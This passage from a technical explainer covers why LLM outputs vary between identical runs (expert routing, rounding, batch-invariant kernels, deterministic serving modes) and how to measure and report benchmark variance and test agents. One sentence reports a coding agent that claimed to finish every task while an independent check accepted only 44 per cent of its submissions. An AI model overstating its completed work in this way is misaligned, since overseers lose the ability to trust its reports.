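For example, a layer might have four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.99 and −1, and use the two with the highest scores. The second and third experts have almost the same weight, about 0.2 each. If rounding lowers the second expert's score by just over 0.01 relative to the third's, the third replaces the second, and a different network produces that part of the output. A small change in the input can therefore cause a jump in the output, whereas in an ordinary layer it would cause only a small change.

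*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) confirms that small amounts of meaningless noise change which experts standard routers choose. It is reasonable to infer that rounding on a busy server does the same, but the study added its noise deliberately, so it doesn't show how often this happens in use. Switching experts may also matter less than it seems. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) studied models made by merging the weights of others and found that different sets of experts often gave similar combined outputs. The average cosine similarity between these outputs was 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction.

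Routing can have this effect without being random itself. The model in the Feynman experiment is a mixture of experts. Once its kernels were batch-invariant, the arithmetic was identical across runs, so the router selected the same experts and all 1,000 texts matched.

Expert-choice routing could create a more direct link between users. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method, in which each expert has a fixed number of places and picks the highest-scoring tokens. If a server pooled tokens from several requests for this selection, one user's text could affect which experts process another's. Vendors rarely publish such details about their hosted models, so attributing variation in any of them to this mechanism would be a guess.

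### Silent changes to the model or the prompt

An update can also change the output even when the user changes nothing. A new fingerprint from OpenAI shows that the server configuration has changed, but not whether the company altered the model's weights, the kernels or something else. Claims that a vendor has silently replaced a model are therefore usually inferences from the outputs. Timing can suggest the cause but not prove it. Changes in load tend to make answers alternate within minutes, while an update should cause a sudden, lasting shift.

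Cooper and colleagues reported that the standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so the input changed when tests ran past midnight. As a result, outputs from different GPUs appeared to diverge on up to 37.6 per cent of problems in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no difference. A tester who had saved only the question, and not the full prompt, would probably have attributed the differences to the hardware. The researchers fixed the date for all their reported experiments.

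### Fixing the order of additions

Someone who runs their own server could process one request at a time, but this wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Differences caused by reusing stored computations would also remain unless they turned off that reuse too.

Batch-invariant kernels let the server continue to process requests in batches. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab divided the work the same way for every batch size, which made the operation about 20 per cent slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, took more effort because its sums get longer as the text does. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and into a different number of pieces under another. The new kernel fixes the length of each piece instead, so with a length of 256, the same 1,000 tokens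 always form three full pieces and one of 232.

In the article's speed test, one GPU generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with Qwen3-8B. This took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with a first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced the deterministic time to 42 seconds, about 60 per cent longer than ordinary vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent in SGLang, another serving program. On three much larger models, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant vLLM produced up to 74 per cent fewer tokens per second.

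Every request in a batch goes through the same kernels, so one request for a deterministic answer can slow down all the others. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests on SGLang. When they made one of the 11 deterministic, throughput fell to 415.

LLM-42 avoids this by checking tokens after generating them. It first generates a short run of tokens with the ordinary fast kernels. It then processes the same tokens again in a block of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order, and compares the two sets of choices. If they agree, it releases the tokens. If they first differ at the third token, for example, it keeps the first two, takes the third from the check and generates the rest again. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check, because small errors in them could affect later tokens.

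Only requests that require deterministic output go through the check. In the test with 11 requests, throughput was 911 tokens per second, about 2 per cent below normal. Even when every request required deterministic output, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6 per cent slower on the other. All these tests used one 8-billion-parameter model, and the SGLang version dates from 2025.

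Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant instead. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. It generated 15 to 324 per cent more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. CoRun suits large test runs that keep the server full, but not a chatbot that receives few requests. With one active request, it became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the fixed batch exceeded 64 places. The researchers tested whether outputs repeat on a fairly small sample, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer, but they also give a proof based on the properties of the kernels.

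Deterministic kernels are also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the answers and another computes the updates, and because of rounding the two compute slightly different probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab found that rewards collapsed partway through a run when nothing corrected for the difference. Training went smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers, and also when the researchers added a standard correction instead.

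### More precision, and identical results on different GPUs

Higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller, but the order of additions can still vary. According to Yuan and colleagues, running a model entirely in FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their LayerCast method stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation, which uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers on MATH500 differed between settings.

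These small errors depend on the hardware. Different GPU generations use different kernels, and their tensor cores (circuits specialised for matrix multiplication) round in different, undocumented ways. Two servers can give different outputs for the same prompt even if each one gives the same output every time. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) treats this problem separately from variation within one server.

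Cooper and colleagues designed ReproFuse, released in September 2026, to give the same results on different GPUs. It avoids tensor cores and uses only a basic multiply-and-add instruction whose result an international standard defines exactly. It also chooses the order of additions from the dimensions of the matrices alone, so neither the type of GPU nor the load on the server affects it. (The protection against changes in load covers batches of up to 64 requests.)

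They compared the methods on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, with three models and four tests. In ordinary BF16, 31 to 100 per cent of problems produced different texts on at least two of the GPUs. With LayerCast, the figure was zero in seven of the 12 combinations of model and test and at most 0.51 per cent in the rest. With ReproFuse, it was zero in 11 combinations, and in the other, the texts differed for one GSM8K problem, though the final answer was the same on all three GPUs. The researchers traced the difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace.

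ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is a slow baseline. ReproFuse does not use tensor cores, which account for much of the speed of ordinary BF16. The tests of repeatability and speed covered only NVIDIA hardware and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether the outputs would match on another company's chips.

### Support in vLLM and SGLang

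Both of the main open-source serving programs now offer a deterministic mode, which is off by default. vLLM's is still in beta. According to an earlier version of vLLM's page on the mode, it required NVIDIA H- or B-series GPUs. The current version also lists older NVIDIA GPUs and hardware from AMD and Intel. The tested models listed there include several mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

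SGLang's deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models when it was introduced in 2025, but SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now gives a configuration for one. The mode also works above temperature zero. SGLang generates the random numbers from a seed attached to each request, so the same prompt and seed produce the same answer wherever the request falls in a batch. Different seeds give different answers, so a tester can collect a varied sample and reproduce every item in it.

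In an independent check, these deterministic modes worked well on some models and less well on others. For *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts alone and in various batches, then tested whether the logits matched to the last bit. They tried each mode with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that matched.

| Program and mode | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma3-4B |
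|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 60 | 24 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 100 | 65 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 100 | 82 |
| SGLang, default | 53 | 27 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 100 | 70 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 100 | 86 |

Gemma 3's poor result on vLLM is less surprising because it is not on vLLM's list of tested models. Qin and colleagues also varied factors other than batch size. When they split Gemma's prompts into chunks of different sizes, as servers do with long prompts, results under vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in none of 90 comparisons. Even on Llama, with SGLang and Triton, logits computed during generation matched those computed by rereading the finished text in only 3 of 384 cases.

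These mismatches are differences in the logits, and many would not change any words in the output. Still, a tester who needs exact repetition should check the particular model and kernel before relying on the setting. Qin and colleagues' own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

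Customers of a hosted model depend on the vendor to switch on any of this. Most current Claude and GPT-6 models don't accept a temperature of zero.

### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

If a model's most probable answer is wrong, a deterministic server will return the same wrong answer every time. It can also repeat a software fault. Qin and colleagues note that a program could meet their definition of determinism and still compute incorrect logits.

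The guarantee also covers only identical prompts. Rewording a question, or adding today's date to it, gives the model a different input and can easily change the logits more than rounding does. The new answer will be as repeatable as the old one but may contradict it.

When two tokens are nearly tied, the one that a deterministic server picks every time depends partly on which kernels it runs. In the Feynman experiment, either continuation would have been correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but a near-tie can also be between a right answer and a wrong one. A test that ran such a question 1,000 times on one deterministic server would get the same answer every time, even though that answer was barely more probable than the other. The same test on another type of GPU might get the other answer every time.

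## How far benchmark scores move between identical runs

A benchmark score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so any question it gets right only some of the time makes the score partly random. Two runs of the same benchmark with the same configuration will usually produce different scores. Whether a lead of two or three points over another model is meaningful depends on how large that difference tends to be.

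### Two sources of error

Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and the model might have scored higher or lower on a different selection. The model might also have sampled different answers to the same questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two with a standard result from statistics. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with some probability *p*, which varies from question to question, and a tester asks *n* questions *K* times each. The variance of the average score is

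$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{nK}$$

The variance of a benchmark score is the sum of two terms, one from the choice of questions and one from the random sampling of answers. Adding questions shrinks both terms, while averaging over more runs shrinks only the second. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a measured score falls within about two standard errors of the true score 95 per cent of the time.

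If a test has 30 questions and the model answers each correctly half the time, the first term is zero because *p* is the same for every question. The drawing error for one run is 9.1 points, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Averaging 64 runs divides it by 8, leaving 1.1 points.

Real questions differ in difficulty. If *p* is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12 and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/6. The standard error for one run is again 9.1 points, but averaging 64 runs reduces it only to 5.4, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions. When answers are scored right or wrong and questions are chosen independently, the standard error of a single run depends only on the expected score and the number of questions. A tester therefore has to repeat the run to find out how much of that error comes from sampling the answers.

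Treating 64 answers to each of 30 questions as answers to 1,920 different questions is an easy mistake. It gives an error of 1.1 points in both examples, but the actual error in the second is almost five times as large.

The right error bar depends on the claim. The drawing error is enough for judging whether the same benchmark would give the same score tomorrow, but a claim that a model is good at competition mathematics also requires the error from the choice of questions. To estimate this, Miller treats the questions as a random sample from an imaginary larger pool, although benchmark makers seldom choose questions that way. Related questions also provide less information than unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error for one of Anthropic's models rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

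Miller advises against removing the error from randomly drawn answers by lowering the temperature to zero. If *p*, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a true-or-false test, greedy decoding turns every *p* above 0.5 into 1 and every other *p* into 0. This triples the variance of *p*, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total error is then as large as for one sampled run, and repeating the run can't reduce it. If *p* is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score also rises, from 67 to 75 per cent.

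When the answer is a single token, a tester can eliminate sampling error by reading the probability of the correct token instead of sampling an answer. This doesn't work when the answer follows a chain of thought or when the vendor withholds token probabilities.

### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

A benchmark's pass@1, pass@k and pass^k scores are averages over its questions. Many published pass@1 scores come from a single run, so they are rough estimates.

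The obvious way to estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or that all *k* do, is to take the share of failed or successful attempts and raise it to a power, but for a small number of attempts this is wrong on average. The standard method counts combinations. If a model solved a task in *c* of *m* attempts, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

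and the tester averages them over all tasks. Suppose a model solved a task in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts form 45 pairs. In 21 of these both attempts failed, and in 3 both succeeded, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53 per cent, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 7 per cent. Squaring the observed 30 per cent would have put pass^2 at 9 per cent.

Pass@k is useful for a product that can try several times and recognise a success, for instance by running a test suite. Without such a check, the user has several answers and no way to choose among them. Pass^k matters when an agent does the same job every day without supervision.

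These measures can also be used to calculate the drawing error, which depends on the average of *p*(1 − *p*). That average equals pass@1 minus pass^2. With two runs, a simpler way to estimate it is to take half the share of questions on which the runs disagree. If two runs of a 500-question test disagree on 20 per cent of the questions, the estimated average is 0.10 and the drawing error of one run is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points.

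### Sixty thousand attempts by coding agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. Automated tests decide whether the agent's change to the code works. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for this kind of work) and Devstral-2 (a coding model with 123 billion parameters).

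Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. The researchers wrote one, nano-agent, and the other, R2E-Gym, was used to train DeepSWE. Each combination of model and scaffold ran ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature zero, which came to 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs.

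| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature (%) | Temperature zero (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. For example, Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym scored 21.4 per cent in one run and 26.4 per cent in another at the same temperature. Ranges are hard to compare across studies because they grow with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, ten runs span about three standard deviations on average, and three runs span about 1.7.

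The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs varies more than either run does, by a factor of √2, so the 95 per cent threshold for a real difference is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.5 \approx 4.2 \text{ points}$$

Two runs of one unchanged agent would differ by at least 2 points about 35 per cent of the time, and by at least 3 points about 16 per cent of the time. A gap of less than about 4 points between two single runs is therefore inconclusive. Published improvements are often this small.

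The threshold limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that a tester will notice a real improvement. If one agent really is 4.2 points better, two single runs will show a gap above the threshold only about half the time. To detect a difference of *Δ* with 80 per cent probability, each agent needs about

$$2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tabulate the results for the smallest, median and largest deviations they observed.

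| True improvement (points) | Runs per agent, *σ* = 0.7 | Runs per agent, *σ* = 1.5 | Runs per agent, *σ* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures all come from the same 500 tasks, so a claim about coding in general must also include Miller's first term, the variance from the choice of tasks. DeepSWE on R2E-Gym scored 34.4 per cent, which implies a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run. Variation between runs accounts for 1.5 points, and the choice of tasks must account for another 1.5, since the two add as squares. Averaging ten runs cuts the run-to-run error to 0.5 points, but the total only falls to 1.6.

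### The same agents at temperature zero

In all six pairs, the standard deviation of the scores was at least as high at temperature zero as at the recommended temperature. The variation appeared both on the developer's hosted service, which ran Devstral-2, and on the researchers' own vLLM servers, which ran the other two models. Rounding differences probably trigger much of this variation, and an agent's tools can add more.

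Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym, while the scores of Devstral-2 and Qwen3-32B barely moved. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE solve problems. Repetitive loops, which greedy decoding often causes in reasoning models, could also explain the drop. A developer who chose temperature zero to make results repeatable would have lost a third or more of DeepSWE's successes without making its results more stable.

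Greedy decoding delayed the point where two runs diverged. For DeepSWE on nano-agent, the median divergence point was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Both are very early in an attempt that may involve dozens of tool calls.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change a class named Paginator in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens matched. In one run, the model then planned to search for the class and looked in a single file, while in the other it planned to check the source code and searched a whole directory. The first run put the change in the wrong place and broke the program, and the second solved the task. The difference at token 94 plausibly decided the result, but a single pair can't prove it. Proof would take many continuations from each version, as in the resampling studies.

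### Successes that come and go

An agent that averages 34.4 per cent might always solve the same 34.4 per cent of tasks, in which case its pass@5 and pass^5 would also be 34.4 per cent. An agent with a 34.4 per cent chance of solving every task could have the same average, but its pass@5 would be 88 per cent and its pass^5 would be 0.5 per cent.

DeepSWE on R2E-Gym was in between, with a pass@5 of 52.9 per cent and a pass^5 of 15.5 per cent. The difference, 37.4 per cent, is the share of tasks on which five attempts would include both a success and a failure. If each task had to be done correctly five times in a row, the success rate would be less than half the headline score.

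Devstral-2 on nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5 per cent, a pass@5 of 76.2 and a pass^5 of 49.1. The same model on R2E-Gym at temperature zero had the largest gain from retrying, 24.9 points from one attempt to five. If its outputs had been perfectly repeatable, retrying would have gained nothing.

### Current models

The models in that study are well behind the best current ones, and newer models may vary less. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models three times each on 1,586 images in which something suggests a wrong count, such as six bottles in packaging printed with "24". They asked each question in a plain version, with a hint about how to count, and as part of a realistic scenario. The table shows the results for the plain version.

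| Model | Average (%) | Standard deviation | Best run minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.11 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.32 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 28.21 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.18 | 0.92 | 1.77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.05 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.13 | 1.26 | 2.52 |

Across the 18 combinations of model and question type, the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 0.07 points, for GPT-6 Astra on the scenarios, to 2.52 points, for Kimi K3. The paper's discussion gives the range as 0.19 to 2.47, which doesn't match its table. The pooled standard deviation was 0.70 points, so two single runs must differ by about 1.9 points before the difference is meaningful.

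This is about half the figure for the coding agents, but the test is three times as long. On 500 questions, the same models would have had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, well within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that current models are inherently much more stable.

Three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. The true value could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one, so Zhang and colleagues may or may not be right that Kimi K3 is the noisiest model and GPT-6 Astra the quietest. Kimi K3's measured standard deviation of 1.26 is also higher than it should be if its answers were independent, since with 1,586 questions and a score of 17 per cent the true value couldn't then exceed 0.95. Either the three runs differed more than usual by chance or something else changed between them.

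Their threshold of 1.9 points is for comparing single runs, so it is stricter than necessary for most of their comparisons, which use averages of three runs. For comparing two of these averages, the threshold falls to about 1.1 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 0.13 points over Claude Fable 5.1 is too small to distinguish the two models under either threshold.

### When one failure ends the test

The rules of some benchmarks magnify small differences. Web-Bench has 50 web-development projects, each with 20 tasks that build on each other. If an agent fails a task twice, it gets no credit for the rest of the project.

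Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing each task within its two attempts. If the 20 tasks counted separately, its score on one project would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. With the stopping rule, the standard deviation is about 33 points, because an agent that fails task 3, for example, also gets no credit for the 17 tasks after it.

In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) tested a system that inspects a web application after a coding model's failed first attempt and gives the model feedback for its second. They ran the models at temperature zero, with and without the system. Because feedback arrives only after the first attempt, they expected first attempts to have the same results in both conditions and treated every difference as noise. On the first attempt, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail with MiniMax M2.7, and 104 of 820 did with GLM-5.

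Those counts probably include some real effects of the feedback. When feedback helps the agent pass task 5, the agent can attempt task 6, which it would otherwise have skipped, and a first-attempt success on task 6 then looks like a random change. The projects with the feedback switched off are a cleaner control, and their results also varied a great deal. On the one built with the Next.js framework, MiniMax M2.7 completed half the tasks in one set of runs and none in the other. Across the five projects that combined a website with a server, its score fell from 38 to 17 per cent.

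Yang and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the agents' environment rather than to token sampling. In their logs, development servers started too slowly, commands timed out and directory listings came back in a different order. However, they ran both models through hosted services, where rounding can also change greedy outputs, and they did not separate the two causes. They estimate that the overall score could differ by 6 points by chance, which is more than the 1.5 points their system gained with MiniMax M2.7.

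### Claimed gains that shrink

The consequences are clearest where many research groups compete on one small test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined models that other groups had trained to reason better about mathematics. The published scores on the 30 problems of AIME'24 were hard to compare because some came from one answer per problem and others from 64, at temperatures from 0 to 0.7.

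Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models on the same software and type of GPU, with sampling settings tuned for each model. They ran the AIME problems with ten seeds and the 500 MATH500 problems with three. The table shows the results and the standard deviation between runs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and five models that other groups trained from it with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME'24 (%) | AIME'25 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
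|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on AIME and two other tests. In the new runs, the three models beat the original on AIME'24 by 0.2 to 2.6 points, which is within the error. DeepScaleR's improvement held up on both sets of AIME problems and on MATH500.

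Chance alone can easily produce a gain like the ones that vanished. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the best of 20 runs of the original model should score about 38 per cent on AIME'24, slightly more than DeepScaleR's average. A group that tested 20 ineffective training recipes once each would get about the same score from its best one.

Hochlehnert and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that the improvements on AIME'24 fall within the variation of the original model. Single runs of the original vary by 4.8 points, but ten-run averages vary by only about 1.5. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is over three times its standard error, even though a lucky single run of the original could match it. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points is more than twice its standard error. On the newer AIME'25 problems, STILL-3's gain shrank to 1.7 points, which chance could easily explain,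 so the researchers' doubts about that model still seem reasonable.

Other claims held up. Models trained on the written solutions of stronger models improved clearly and consistently. OpenThinker-7B, for example, averaged 30.5 per cent on AIME'24, compared with 12.3 per cent for the model it started from.

### A stable benchmark

On MATH500, the standard deviation of the original model's score was 0.3 points, one sixteenth of that on AIME'24. As in the rounding experiments, the score probably varied less because MATH500 has more problems and few of them are borderline for a model that solves 85 per cent. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but the five derived models also had far lower standard deviations than on AIME, from 0.2 to 1.9 points.

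The high scores that make MATH500 results more stable also make the benchmark less useful for comparing models, because they leave less room for a better model to pull ahead. DeepScaleR led the original model by about 8 points on both AIME tests but by only 3 on MATH500.

Stability also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with a method called SimpleRL-Zoo, averaged 12.0 per cent on MATH500, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points across runs. If the answers varied independently, the standard deviation at that score would be at most 1.5 points, so something must have changed many answers together. The model may have followed the expected answer format more often in some runs than in others.

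### What to report

*Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for researchers who use models to produce data, for example by classifying texts or assigning scores. It lists silent model updates, rounding and expert routing as causes of variation, along with deliberate sampling, so a paper that reports only the temperature leaves out most of what could have changed.

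Other guidelines recommend recording much the same configuration details. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) lists the exact model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the software and the date of access. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a standard for software-engineering research, adds the time of day and, if the vendor supports one, the seed. For systems with several parts, *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) also recommends recording the settings of any model used as a judge and keeping a copy of the retrieved documents.

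Even a complete record of a test may not let anyone repeat it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) explains that nobody can use an OpenAI fingerprint to return to an earlier server configuration. The guidelines recommend archiving the raw outputs, which at least lets other researchers check the scoring.

A paper needs to report the number of questions, the number of runs and a measure of spread with each score, and to name that measure. The 1.5 in "34.4 ± 1.5" could be the standard deviation of single runs or the standard error of their average, and after ten runs the first is about three times the second. A full statement for DeepSWE on R2E-Gym would be that it solved an average of 34.4 per cent of 500 tasks over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error of that average is 0.5 points for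 these tasks, or 1.6 if the claim extends to similar tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend reporting pass@k and pass^k, which show how reliable the individual successes are.

A second team that repeats the work should not expect the same number. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* proposes that researchers set a margin in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the reported average, and count a replication as successful if its result falls within it. This works well when the reported average comes from many runs, but if the original figure came from a single run, a faithful replication would fall outside the margin about 16 per cent of the time.

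### The cost of repetition

Running agents repeatedly takes a lot of compute. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 attempts used 25.6 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per attempt and 213 million per run of the benchmark. The two models they hosted themselves took about 3,500 hours of GPU time. Detecting a 1-point improvement between two agents at the median deviation requires 36 runs of each, or about 15 billion tokens in total at the same rate.

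Question-and-answer tests cost much less, but reasoning still uses many tokens. One pass of Gemini 3.8 Flash through the three versions of *DecoyCount* took 4,980 requests and 29.1 million output tokens, 99 per cent of them for reasoning.

For a fixed number of answers, asking new questions estimates the average score more precisely than repeating old ones. Suppose a tester can collect 300 answers, and *p*, the probability of a correct answer, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking 300 questions once each gives a standard error of 2.9 points, while asking 30 questions ten times each gives 5.8. Repeats make sense when no more questions exist, when the claim is about those particular questions, or when the tester needs pass^k.

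In those cases the first few repeats bring most of the benefit. With the same spread of difficulty, a second answer to every question removes a third of the total variance and a fourth brings the reduction to half. No number of answers can remove more than two thirds. In another of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. Ten answers per question instead of one lower the smallest difference that the test would usually detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Miller slightly overstates one term, and the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.)

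A tester can also choose the number of runs after a small trial. Two or three runs give a rough standard deviation, which the tester can put into the formula for *Δ* to find how many more the comparison needs. For a 10-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, one run per agent is usually enough.

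## Testing for regressions and rare failures

An ordinary software test gives a program one input and compares the output with the one right answer. If a calculator returns 13 for 3 × 4, the test fails every time it is run. Programmers rerun thousands of these tests after every change to find regressions, which are faults in something that used to work.

Comparing output with a stored answer doesn't work well for language models. "Your refund is on its way" and "We have sent your money back" may both be acceptable replies, but such a test would reject at least one of them. A test can also pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the system, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. Programmers call such a test flaky. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), 2 to 16 per cent of test failures in large software projects are flaky. Programmers usually treat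 flakiness as a defect to remove, but with a sampled model they have to design tests that allow for it.

### Checking properties instead of exact text

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output passes. For the refund agent, the oracle could check that the order number exists in the database, that the refund is no larger than the price paid, and that the agent looked up the order before issuing the refund. Many different replies meet these conditions. Property-based testing checks conditions like these, usually on a wide range of inputs that a program generates.

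Metamorphic testing works even when nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then compares the two outputs. For example, a refund decision should stay the same if the customer's name changes, and the refund for two identical items should be twice the refund for one. With a sampled model, the tester has to compare rates over many runs, because single outputs can differ by chance. If the agent approves a request 90 per cent of the time under either name, one run with each name will still give different decisions 18 per cent of the time.

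A faulty oracle can make a good model look bad, as happened when Karmakar and Chatterjee scored chains of thought by their first character. An oracle can also accept bad work, especially if it relies on an agent's own report that the work is finished. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), one of four models submitted work in every attempt, but an independent check accepted only 44 per cent of its submissions.

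If a language model does the testing, its verdicts can vary too. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the touchscreen systems in cars. The researchers ran six scenarios five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three scenarios gave the same result every time, including one in which the agent found a known fault in the language menu. Scenarios with many steps were less stable, mostly because some runs ended in an error before reaching a verdict. The runs that reached a verdict agreed. But five identical results are weak evidence of stability, because a result with a probability of 55 per cent would appear five times in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

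### Setting a required pass rate

A tester can run the same test repeatedly and require a minimum pass rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends 10 to 50 runs for a complete agent task. It also suggests a "flakiness budget" for each test, under which a pass rate of 85 to 95 per cent is acceptable and a rate of 40 to 60 per cent means the test needs a redesign.

Ten runs are too few for most purposes. Suppose an agent should succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the tester requires at least nine passes out of ten. An agent that meets the standard exactly would fail this test 26 per cent of the time, and one whose success rate had dropped to 75 per cent would pass it 24 per cent of the time. If the tester instead requires at least 42 passes out of 50, these error rates fall to 6 and 9 per cent.

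*AgentAssay* adapts the sequential probability ratio test, a standard method that reduces the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester chooses two success rates to tell apart, such as 90 and 75 per cent, and tracks the likelihood of the results so far under the lower rate divided by their likelihood under the higher rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5, and each pass by 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83. For error rates of about 5 per cent in both directions, the tester stops when the ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19. Four failures in a row would be enough to reject the agent, and 17 passes in a row to accept it.

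A lower pass rate doesn't show which part of the agent changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends comparing the agent's actions at each step over many runs before and after the update. If the refund agent used to look up the order in 64 per cent of runs and now does so in 45 per cent, the tester should examine that step first.

### Telling a real decline from chance

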